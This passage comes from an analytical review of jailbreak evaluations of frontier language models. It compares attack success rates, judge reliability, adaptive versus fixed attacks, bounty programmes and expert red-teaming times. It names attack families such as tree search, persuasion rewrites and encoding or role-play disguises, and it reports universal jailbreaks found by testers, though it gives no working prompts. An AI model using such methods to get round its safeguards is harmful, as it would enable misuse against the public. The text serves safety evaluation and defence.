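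The original requests succeeded 3.84 per cent of the time and the rewritten ones 55.14 per cent, with rates from 36.83 to 64.68 per cent for the five styles. The paper's headline figure is 55.75 per cent "overall", although a total that included the original requests should be lower than the rate for the rewritten ones. The two figures presumably cover different sets of prompts, and the difference is too small to matter.

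Every provider's models did worse on the rewritten requests, but by very different amounts. Anthropic's models had the lowest attack success rate, at 16.73 per cent. The rate was around 42 per cent for OpenAI's models and above 65 per cent for those of several other companies. Wei and colleagues' theory of mismatched generalisation would predict this.

The size of the effect is harder to trust than its direction. Three open-weight models judged the replies by majority vote, and people reviewed the uncertain cases. The models were told to count a reply as unsafe if it contained instructions or technical details that enable harm, or if it engaged positively with an unsafe request by offering advice. Advice about elections had the highest rate of any category, at 68.99 per cent, so a "success" here may be much less serious than help with a weapon. Rewriting a request also changes the form of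 the reply. A model that has to interpret a strange passage may produce a commentary that a judge mistakes for instructions, an error that the original requests don't invite.

### Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested some of the best-defended models available. Franco, who heads an AI security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including hate speech, copyright infringement, malware and child safety. He first attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and added Fable 5.1 some months later.

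The attacks fell into four families. In tree search, an attacker model develops several prompts at once and drops the weak ones. Iterative rewriting revises a prompt after each refusal. Persuasion rewords the request once, without using the target's replies. Fixed disguises, such as encodings and standard role-play templates, never change in response to the target.

Franco had a model score each reply during the attack, then had five models from five companies judge every apparent success again. The main results count only replies that at least four of the five rated harmful.

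| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative rewriting (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| The same, if one judge of five is enough | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| The same, if all five must agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

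The rates are low compared with Young's, but they still amount to thousands of harmful replies, which an attacker model obtained without any human expert. Most successful searches needed only one or two rounds of revision. Failure rates were above average for some types of request. Across the tree search and persuasion attacks, Opus 4.8 failed on 9.24 per cent of cybersecurity requests, compared with 0.28 per cent for Fable 5 and 1.17 per cent for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6 per cent of requests about psychological manipulation.

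The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst on the combined measure, but Franco tested it with a different attacker model, so part of the rise could come from a better attacker. However, the two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family, and a better one would probably have helped about as much in tree search as in persuasion. The rate rose by less than a factor of two in tree search but by a factor of 18 in persuasion. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible, but not its exact size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the rise came from the change of attacker.

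The models also differed in how often they replied at all. Opus 4.8 returned some text to 91.0 per cent of the attempts in tree search and persuasion, Fable 5.1 to 76.4 per cent and Fable 5 to 56.1 per cent. Among attempts that drew a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often on Opus 4.8 (10.13 per cent) and Fable 5 (9.74 per cent). Franco infers that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes largely from declining to engage. This helps developers understand why a model resists, but the success rate across all attempts is the relevant one for an attacker, because an empty reply is a failure.

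### The experiments side by side

| Study | Models | Requests | Attack | Judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 10, none from the Claude, Gemini or GPT-5 families | 100 | Parallel conversations, ending at the first success | The attacker model | 42–100% |
| Conley and Chang, single-turn | 15 closed | 2,006 prompts per model | One message | Cisco's existing labels | 2.19–64.91% |
| Conley and Chang, multi-turn | The same 15 | About 466 attacks per model | Conversations | Cisco's existing labels | 7.89–88.30% |
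| Galisai and colleagues | 31 | Original and rewritten versions of the same requests | One message | Majority of three models | 3.84% before rewriting, 55.14% after |
| Franco | 3 Claude models | 7,826 | Tree search and persuasion | At least four of five models | 2.72–8.19% |

Young reports a 100 per cent attack success rate for Mistral Large 3 and Franco reports 2.72 per cent for Fable 5, but they used different requests, attacks and judges, and the judge alone can change a rate several times over. The models probably do differ a great deal, but these rates don't show that Fable 5 is 37 times as safe.

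### How much depends on the judge

Franco's iterative attack on Opus 4.8 shows how large this effect can be. The second round of judging confirmed only 15.5 per cent of the successes flagged in the first. The confirmed success rate was 7.66 per cent, whereas the first judge alone would have given about 49 per cent. An attack guided by a judge tends to find that judge's mistakes as well as the target's, because it continues until the judge flags a success. Young's results had no comparable second round, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

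Adding judges doesn't automatically solve the problem. One of the three judges in an earlier version of Franco's study confirmed 99 to 100 per cent of the flagged replies, so it added nothing to the vote. Among the present five, GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5 per cent of all flagged replies and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0 per cent, so if all five must agree, the outcome depends mostly on Gemini. Franco writes that this stricter rule cuts every model's rate by a similar factor, but in his data it cuts the rate by a factor of about four for Opus 4.8 and two for Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than Fable 5.1 under the two most lenient rules, and Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

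Nguyen and colleagues examined why such disagreements arise. The translation attacks scored 96.0 per cent with a word filter, 62.7 per cent with a classifier trained on human preferences, and 2.7 per cent by the StrongREJECT criteria. When the researchers read the replies that the classifier's scorer had selected for one target model, Vicuna, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Vicuna had treated the message as a translation exercise, so these replies contained neither a refusal phrase for the word filter to detect nor any help with the request.

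The classifier found no successes for an attack based on nested fictional scenes, while the StrongREJECT judge found a success rate of 37.3 per cent. For persuasion, the figures were 6.7 and 52.7 per cent. The judges differ in more than strictness, so a simple correction cannot reconcile their results, and the choice of judge determines which attack looks most dangerous. The number of attempts also affects the ranking. On Vicuna, under the original settings, rewriting succeeded 64 per cent of the time and nested fiction 32 per cent. When both could produce at most five replies, rewriting fell to 16 per cent and nested fiction rose to 66 per cent. That change also reduced the rewriting attack to a single starting point, so the number of replies may not be the only cause of the reversal.

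People have to read the replies to establish which judge is right. Biroli had people read 500 replies from tests of random alterations, without knowing how the judges had scored them. On one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the readers agreed that a reply was harmful in only 14 per cent of the cases flagged by the main judge, Granite Guardian, and in 79 per cent of those flagged by a second judge, the HarmBench classifier. Granite Guardian had flagged 4.4 per cent of the replies and HarmBench 0.3 per cent.

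HarmBench's flags are more trustworthy than Granite Guardian's, but the readers also found harm in 3 per cent of the replies that both judges had passed. Those replies make up about 95 per cent of the total, so 3 per cent of them would be nearly ten times the number that HarmBench flagged. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 1 to 9 per cent, but even at 1 per cent, both judges would have missed more harmful replies than either correctly identified. Granite Guardian's rate of 4.4 per cent may therefore be near the truth by accident, because its false alarms roughly offset the harmful replies it missed.

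Other checks suggest that missed successes are common. One can work out their effect from two quantities. Precision is the share of a judge's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of true successes that it flags. The two together give

measured ASR / true ASR = recall / precision,

if each request gets one reply. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared an automated grader with a human annotator on 618 replies, most of them difficult cases. Its precision was 0.85 and its recall 0.69, so it found about 81 per cent as many successes as the annotator did.

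The errors can be far larger. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested automated judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it overstated the success rate by about 17 per cent. Three general chat models used as judges had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94 but a recall of 0.06 to 0.65. On those figures, the best could have reported at most 80 per cent of the true success rate, and the worst less than a tenth. Placing harmless text around an unchanged harmful reply also reversed the chat models' verdicts at least 57 per cent of the time.

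Real replies can confuse judges in the same way without anyone intending it. Franco read a sample of confirmed successes against Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth of the replies began with a refusal or warning and then supplied what the attacker wanted. Someone who read only the opening would mark these as failed attacks.

The judge's errors also depend on the subject. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested its own judge and found that it missed 23.6 per cent of true jailbreaks overall, 33 per cent in biology and 11.4 per cent in cybersecurity, but raised few false alarms. A low measured success rate for biology may therefore partly reflect jailbreaks that the judge missed.

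Some disagreement comes from definitions, and greater accuracy will not remove it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six judging methods, counts partly successful answers as successes, whereas Young counts only those with the top score. Five of the six methods use a language model, and the researchers used the same model for all five because a method's accuracy can change with the model that applies it. Nguyen and colleagues likewise note that their own judge applied the StrongREJECT criteria with a different model from the original, so the original accuracy checks do not establish how accurate their judge is.

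### Why a fixed list of attacks understates the risk

Even with a perfect judge, testers must choose which attacks to run. Many use a fixed list of known techniques. These tests take few resources, are repeatable, and show whether a new version of a model has become more vulnerable to old attacks. But a developer can train a model against any known list, so a good score may reflect that training rather than resistance to attacks in general. An early example was Claude v1.3, which resisted role-play attacks but not others.

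Franco's results show the same pattern on a much newer model. Fixed disguises succeeded on Opus 4.8 in 0.17 per cent of attempts, and tree search in 8.52 per cent. The rates differ fifty-fold partly because the first counts each of the six disguises as a separate attempt on the same request, while the second counts each request once. The disguises succeeded 80 times in total, so they worked on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or about 1 per cent. Tree search therefore worked on at least eight times as many requests as all six disguises together, and a test that used only the disguises would have missed most of the weakness.

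In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues report that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. As the title suggests, a developer has to settle on a defence and release it before an attacker can study how it responds and design an attack for it. Testing with a fixed list of attacks reverses this order, because the list was compiled before the defence existed or without regard to it. In *STACK* (2026), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built a layered defence that held the success rate of fixed attacks for catastrophic requests to 0 per cent, then reached 71 per cent with an attack adapted to it.

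By this standard, even Franco's searches are only partly adaptive. They respond to individual refusals, but nobody designed them around Claude's particular safeguards, and each search stops after a few rounds. The second round of judging can remove false successes but cannot recover real ones that the first judge missed. For both reasons, his rates are better read as a lower bound on how often a determined attacker would succeed against the model. Franco did not account for output filters or monitoring, which may make the product harder to attack than the model alone.

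The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill and effort. An attack may fail because the defence is good or because the attacker is weak. A more capable attacker model, such as a reasoning model, might raise every rate in the comparison table. If researchers design a separate attack for each target, the targets also become harder to compare.

Fixed lists can also overstate the average success rate for ordinary harmful prompts when researchers choose prompts because they worked before, as Cisco partly did. Such lists still don't show how well a new attack would work.

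### Comparisons that hold up

The finding that reasoning lowers attack success rates is among the more secure results. It appeared in models from two companies, in experiments with different attacks and scoring methods. The judge's false alarms are unlikely to explain it in Young's data. Kimi K2 Thinking gave about 28 replies per request and Kimi K2 about 13, so the judge had more chances to record a false success for the reasoning model, yet attacks on that model still had a much lower success rate. The finding applies to general attacks like those in these studies and cannot be extended to attacks that exploit the reasoning.

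The advantage of tree search over fixed disguises should also hold, at least on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco tested both methods with the same requests and the same two rounds of judging, and the gap remains when counting requests instead of attempts. Galisai and colleagues' comparison of original and rewritten requests is similarly strong because it kept the aims, models and judges the same. Judges may well make more mistakes on the rewritten prompts, so the 51-point rise in success rate may be too high. But to explain the whole rise, they would have to be wrong about nearly every apparent success among the rewritten requests, which is hard to believe.

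Rankings of models are weaker evidence. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 holds for every judging rule and with the same attacker, so it is fairly reliable for these attacks. But in Conley and Chang's multi-turn test, seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI had rates between 11 and 17 per cent, and their order may be largely due to chance. With about 466 attacks on each model, the margin of error is around 3 percentage points either way, and it is larger if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. Sampling error cannot explain the gap between these seven and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, which had a rate of 88.30 per cent.

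Claude models did comparatively well in both studies that covered several large providers, although the studies used different attacks and judges. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed less often than any Claude model under multi-turn attacks, but it failed on 34 per cent of single messages, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for the Claude models. An attacker who can choose the method will use the one that works, so the higher of a model's two rates is more relevant to its security.

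## Expert red-teaming, bounties and the cost of a universal jailbreak

Suppose testers try 100 techniques on a model and report an average ASR of 5 per cent. Every technique may have worked on 5 per cent of the requests, or five techniques may have worked on every request and the other 95 on none. In the second case, an attacker who knows one of those five can use the model as though it had no safeguards. For the best-defended models, testers therefore search for such a technique, called a universal jailbreak, and report how much effort it took to find one, in hours of expert work or dollars of model use.

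Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks. They argue that a novice attempting a weapons project needs answers that cover its many steps, give specific details instead of general knowledge, and are reliable, because the novice can't check them.

The effort needed to break a model can also distinguish between models with the same ASR. Two models might both refuse every prompt on a public list of attacks, although an expert could break one in an afternoon and would need a month for the other. But hours of expert work are hard to compare, because what an hour achieves depends on who is doing the work, what tools they have already built and how much of the safeguards they can see.

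### The UK AI Security Institute's times

The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Xander Davies said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, that his team at the institute had broken every system it had tried. He compared how long universal jailbreaks took to find.

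| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes (older model) | Over 7 hours (newer model) |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours is about 40-fold, but the two times measure somewhat different work. The team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes included little or no searching. It presumably had to find a new attack for the newer model. The comparison still shows real progress, because if the team needed a new attack, the developer had at least dealt with the public ones.

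Davies calls time a "pretty rough" metric. If the team has the same chance of success in every hour of work, a single search that took seven hours is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. A second team, or the same team in a different week, might have reported a very different number.

The contrast between biological misuse and other harms is easier to interpret because it concerns one model. Davies attributes it to developers' dedicated work on a narrow set of requests, and he thinks such work has done more for security than general gains in capability. The contrast also explains why reports about the same model seem to contradict each other. A developer can truthfully report strong resistance to requests about biological weapons on the same day that users post screenshots of the model answering other requests it should have refused.

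Seven hours is a working day for one specialist, which would hardly deter a well-funded group. Davies expects attacks to grow more sophisticated as defences improve, and says his team has had to develop better attacks over two years. Because the team was improving over the period when these times were recorded, a model that takes it seven hours to jailbreak today might have taken much longer in 2023.

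### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In 2026 the institute broke the cybersecurity safeguards of two successive OpenAI models. It developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. The six-hour figure predates those updates, and nobody has published a comparable time for the version customers received.

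For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "several rounds" of testing by the institute, without giving a number. After each round, OpenAI tried to fix what the institute had found. The testers had far more information than an ordinary attacker. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy it enforced and, in real time, the classifiers' labels for each message.

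The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks that involved finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, and they didn't appear to lower its scores on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI says that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks the institute reported. It makes a stronger claim about four private red-teaming organisations, saying that it mitigated all their findings before launch. OpenAI doesn't report that the institute retested the final version and failed to break it. The institute expects further red-teaming to uncover similar jailbreaks.

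OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of practical cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6 per cent without the jailbreak. With the original safeguards on, the attacker could still complete 10.0 per cent. After OpenAI added further protections, this fell to zero.

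That zero applies to one attack, which OpenAI already knew about when it designed the fix. Cybersecurity may have remained the weaker area partly because the company's monitoring system missed more of the high-risk cases there. By OpenAI's own figures, the system caught 80.6 per cent of the high-risk cyber cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples, compared with 94.8 per cent of the biology ones. It also has to allow a good deal of legitimate security work, such as debugging and checking code for flaws, which can look much like the early stages of an attack.

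OpenAI is less concerned about narrow jailbreaks in cybersecurity, because serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. The institute's jailbreaks worked over long tasks, which makes its results more worrying.

### Anthropic's bounty tests

Anthropic has tried to estimate how much effort a universal jailbreak takes by paying many outsiders to attack the same defence. Sharma and colleagues ran the first of these tests through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three.

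The participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by classifiers for requests and responses, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a version of the model without safety training typically gave. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak and paid $95,000 in total. It estimated from usage logs and participants' own reports that they spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

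None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When Anthropic counted only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report had more than five, and no participant had more than six across all their reports. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

Even the partial successes may overstate what participants obtained. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the automatic scoring, so many high-scoring answers were less useful than they looked. The test also exposed a fault that classifier scores would not have revealed. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that its software was releasing up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the response. Anthropic attributed this to the deployment rather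 than the classifier, but an attacker could exploit it either way.

Sharma and colleagues use the best participant's result to estimate how much partial success would help with a real project. They assume a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a project needed detailed answers at all ten of its steps, the chance of success would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. The calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard and allows no retries, so an attacker who could spend a week rephrasing failed questions would do better.

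The greatest weakness of the 2025 result is that the guarded model could not have been sold, because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to guard against chemical-weapons misuse, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7 per cent. This version blocked over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, but the bounty participants, who spent thousands of hours attacking the first system, never tested it.

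A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported human tests of systems that refused far less. They began with a version of the older design with separate classifiers for requests and responses. Attackers could beat it when the request and the response each looked harmless alone, so the next design, the exchange classifier, reads the two together. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run.

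Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by screening all traffic with a small classifier and passing only about 10 per cent of it to a better one. In the final production version, a linear probe does the first screening and passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic. The probe applies a simple formula to signals the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation.

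In these tests, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A universal jailbreak gets it to answer all eight.

| | Older design | Exchange classifier | Two-stage version | Production version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
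| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Universal jailbreaks found in the programme | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Computing cost (older design = 100) | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |

During the 2025 bounty, the older design refused nearly half of all traffic, and no one found a universal jailbreak. Once Anthropic set it to refuse very little, participants found four, which they said took an average of 27 hours each. Part of the robustness reported in 2025 therefore probably came from refusing so much. The only universal jailbreak found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

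The savings in computing are large and hardly in doubt, but the gain in security is less certain because so few high-risk vulnerabilities were found. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards between programmes. The production version received about 1,736 hours of attack, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. That is encouraging but doesn't settle whether it is safer than the two-stage version.

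### A price for breaking each model

Only developers and their chosen partners can run most of these tests, and each developer sets its own questions. FAR.AI wanted a test it could run the same way on every company's model. It chose to measure the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, and published the results in *AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026.

FAR.AI compiled 67 techniques, adapting most from papers, code repositories and online forums and devising a few itself. They include 23 ways of delivering a harmful request, along with additions such as personas, disguises and scripted follow-up messages. A program combined techniques at random to create 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work without tailoring them to a particular model.

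The test had 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If the attack worked on at least half, FAR.AI tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, on the full 72. An attack counted as universal for a domain if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests.

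| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Total | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. About 6 per cent of the random attacks were universal for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2 and 46 per cent. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more efficiently.

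The dollar figures need some care. The $58 is an average over all the jailbreaks found, but an attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 are variations on the same idea. FAR.AI therefore also estimated the cost of a first success, which is roughly

price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack.

The cost of finding a universal jailbreak depends partly on how many requests an attacker needs to check that a technique is reliable. FAR.AI assumes eight requests for a quick screening and 103 for a full check. In the four domains other than biology, it estimates that finding a first universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In biology the estimate is over $14,200 for both models, because the random search found none. Skipping the screening and fully checking every candidate would raise the cost for Gemini in chemistry from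 $307 to about $3,300.

The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 0.3 per cent of such attacks would. Someone drawing attacks from the same pool would then need at least 333 attempts on average, which FAR.AI converts into dollars. The bound is the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to jailbreak.

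For its headline gap of more than a hundredfold, FAR.AI also compared an average cost for the weak models with a minimum cost of a first success for the strong ones. With the cost of a first success for both groups, the gap outside biology is still at least 24-fold to 139-fold, depending on the model and domain. FAR.AI found the same ranking when it varied the assumptions behind the estimate.

The biology results are more reassuring than the totals suggest. The random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, and the expert found none for Grok 4.5 either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, is therefore wrong to state that a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked across every domain. The attacks were universal in at least one domain, not necessarily in all of them.

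FAR.AI's judge missed a third of the true successes in biology, so some universal jailbreaks there may not have been counted. An attack had to succeed on 54 of the 72 requests to count as universal, but if the misses were random, one that worked on all 72 would score only 48 on average. Still, under the same judge, ten of the expert's biology attacks on the earlier Grok 4.3 counted as universal, so the drop to zero on Grok 4.5 probably reflects some real improvement. In the other four domains, the expert found about as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more.

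Judge error is less likely to explain the clean results of the strongest models. FAR.AI's staff read 100 randomly chosen replies from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which then represented the best-defended group, and found no true jailbreaks after a second check. They did not do the same for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Alongside the results, FAR.AI set out a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a model to have reasonable, up-to-date protections, so that no readily discoverable attack of the kinds tested can reliably obtain help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. FAR.AI chose attacks that other companies' products already resist, and it recommends publicly described defences, including monitors that check the model's reasoning and internal signals. Failing the standard is therefore strong evidence that a developer could have done more, though passing shows only that the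 developer has dealt with a known set of problems.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July 2026 and found no universal jailbreak. Days earlier, OpenAI had reported that the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests. GPT-5.5 also passed FAR.AI's test after the institute broke an earlier configuration in six hours.

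The most important difference is that the institute could adapt its attacks. Its testers could watch the monitor's reasoning, see which part of an attack had triggered it and change that part. FAR.AI fixed all 1,500 of its attacks in advance and left out every method that learns from the target's replies, because running such a search for so many attacks would have cost too much. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. McKenzie and colleagues' attack on their own layered defence had already shown how much adapting an attack can matter.

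The tasks also differed. FAR.AI scored written replies to a single message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up. The institute's jailbreaks also worked when the model was using software tools for long technical tasks, where a monitor has to recognise a harmful project from many steps that each look ordinary. A model that is good at refusing to explain an attack can still be poor at noticing that it is helping with one.

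Timing may explain part of the result. The institute tested versions of GPT-5.6 before launch, and OpenAI had worked on the reported jailbreaks by the time FAR.AI tested the public model, so some of the institute's techniques may have stopped working. Timing can't be the whole explanation if the institute is right that more testing would uncover similar jailbreaks.

The two results are compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attacks assembled from mostly public parts, but not a skilled team that could see how its safeguards responded. Real attackers face conditions somewhere between those of the two tests, since they can adapt but can't read the monitor's reasoning. To measure how much that access helped, the institute could have a second team attack the public product without it and compare how long each team took.

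FAR.AI's $14,200 bound on the cost of breaking the model applies only to an attacker who draws random combinations from FAR.AI's collection, which a skilled attacker would have no reason to do. In this case, six hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000 even at $500 an hour, plus the charges for using the model.

### What a null result proves

When testers find no universal jailbreak, the result applies to a particular model version, set of methods and budget. It is stronger evidence that the model is robust if the same methods work on other models, because a test that finds nothing on any model may only show that the attacks were poor. FAR.AI's test is good evidence by this standard. Nearly half of its 500 expert attacks were universal for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than three quarters were for Grok 4.5, but none were for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

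Even a large test can miss jailbreaks. FAR.AI's parts can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The random search can't rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that 0.3 per cent of them are universal, which would mean some 300,000 universal attacks. Attackers who search better than at random might find one quickly.

The same caution applies to bounty hours. If 4,720 hours of searching produce no success, and the chance of success is the same in every hour, we can be 95 per cent confident that finding one takes at least about 1,570 hours on average. But that average covers both newcomers and specialists, working for the rewards on offer. In the programme, 569,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's two-stage version. Expert red-teamers outside the programme then found several, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues call substantial effort.

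Testers may also fail to find a jailbreak partly because they have attacked the developer's defences before. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI for attacking versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Red-teaming is supposed to improve security this way, but the developer may already have trained its defences against the testers' favourite techniques. If so, resisting those testers is weaker evidence that the model would resist an attacker who uses different techniques.

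Null results also go out of date when the model or the attacks change. FAR.AI found nothing on Fable 5 in its July tests, which did not include Fable 5.1. Franco's persuasion attacks later succeeded much more often on Fable 5.1, though with a newer attacker model. A developer that replaces a model or loosens a classifier to reduce false alarms has to test the new combination of model and classifier, and a new attack is a reason to retest even an unchanged model.

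## How model capability affects jailbreaks

A more capable model may resist jailbreaks better, but it may also be better at jailbreaking other models and more useful to an attacker once jailbroken. The first effect would reduce the risk of misuse and the other two would increase it, so each needs separate evidence.

### Do more capable models resist better?

In data that Davies presented in a December 2025 talk, more capable models tended to be more robust to attack, but the relationship was weak (R² = 0.097). The data came from a competition his team ran with the security company Grey Swan AI, in which people tried to break a range of models. Davies measured capability by each model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which he calls a flawed measure. When he began working on jailbreaks, some people expected that a smarter model would understand its situation well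 enough that nobody could get harmful help from it.

A straight line through the GPQA scores accounts for just under 10 per cent of the variation in robustness (the R²), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. Davies considers this far too weak to explain the 40-fold increase in his team's jailbreak times, which he credits to developers' spending on safeguards. Even this weak correlation may overstate the effect of capability itself, because the companies that can afford the most capable models can also afford the most work on safeguards. The same problem affects any argument based on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are both very capable and very heavily defended.

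*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models of different ages, using 60 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if the model understood the harmful aim and gave a complete answer. Attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and the trend was clearest within the same model family.

This is good evidence that old attacks stop working, but weaker evidence that capability is the reason. A newer model is usually more capable, but its developer has also had longer to study published attacks and train against them. Huang and colleagues wrote their attack prompts with the help of two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4o mini, and did not adapt the prompts to each target. Their test therefore has the weaknesses of any fixed list of prompts.

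The capability of the judge can distort such comparisons too. Huang and colleagues used two models to judge a set of difficult replies by the StrongREJECT criteria. GPT-4o mini recognised 25.71 per cent of the true successes, and the much stronger GPT-5.1 recognised none. The researchers think a more capable model applies a strict rule more strictly. A research group that upgraded its judge along with the models it tests could therefore record a fall in success rates even if the newer models were no harder to jailbreak.

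### When incompetence looks like safety

Huang and colleagues also noticed that attacks succeeded less often on some small models than on larger ones. The small models often couldn't follow a complicated attack and produced incoherent or irrelevant replies, which the judge correctly marked as failures. GPT-3.5 Turbo's confused replies to Base64 were an earlier example.

The attack success rate combines two things:

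ASR = share of requests the model goes along with × share of those it answers properly.

Suppose a small model refuses 10 per cent of disguised requests but understands and answers only 20 per cent of the rest. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 18 per cent. A larger model that refuses 50 per cent of the requests and answers 90 per cent of the rest has an ASR of 45 per cent. The larger model's ASR is two and a half times as high, even though it refuses five times as often.

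The small model's ASR of 18 per cent reasonably measures the harm it can do under this attack, since garbled replies are useless to an attacker. But it is a poor guide to how well the safety training works or how the next version will perform. If the developer makes the model more capable without making it refuse more often, the ASR will rise towards 90 per cent.

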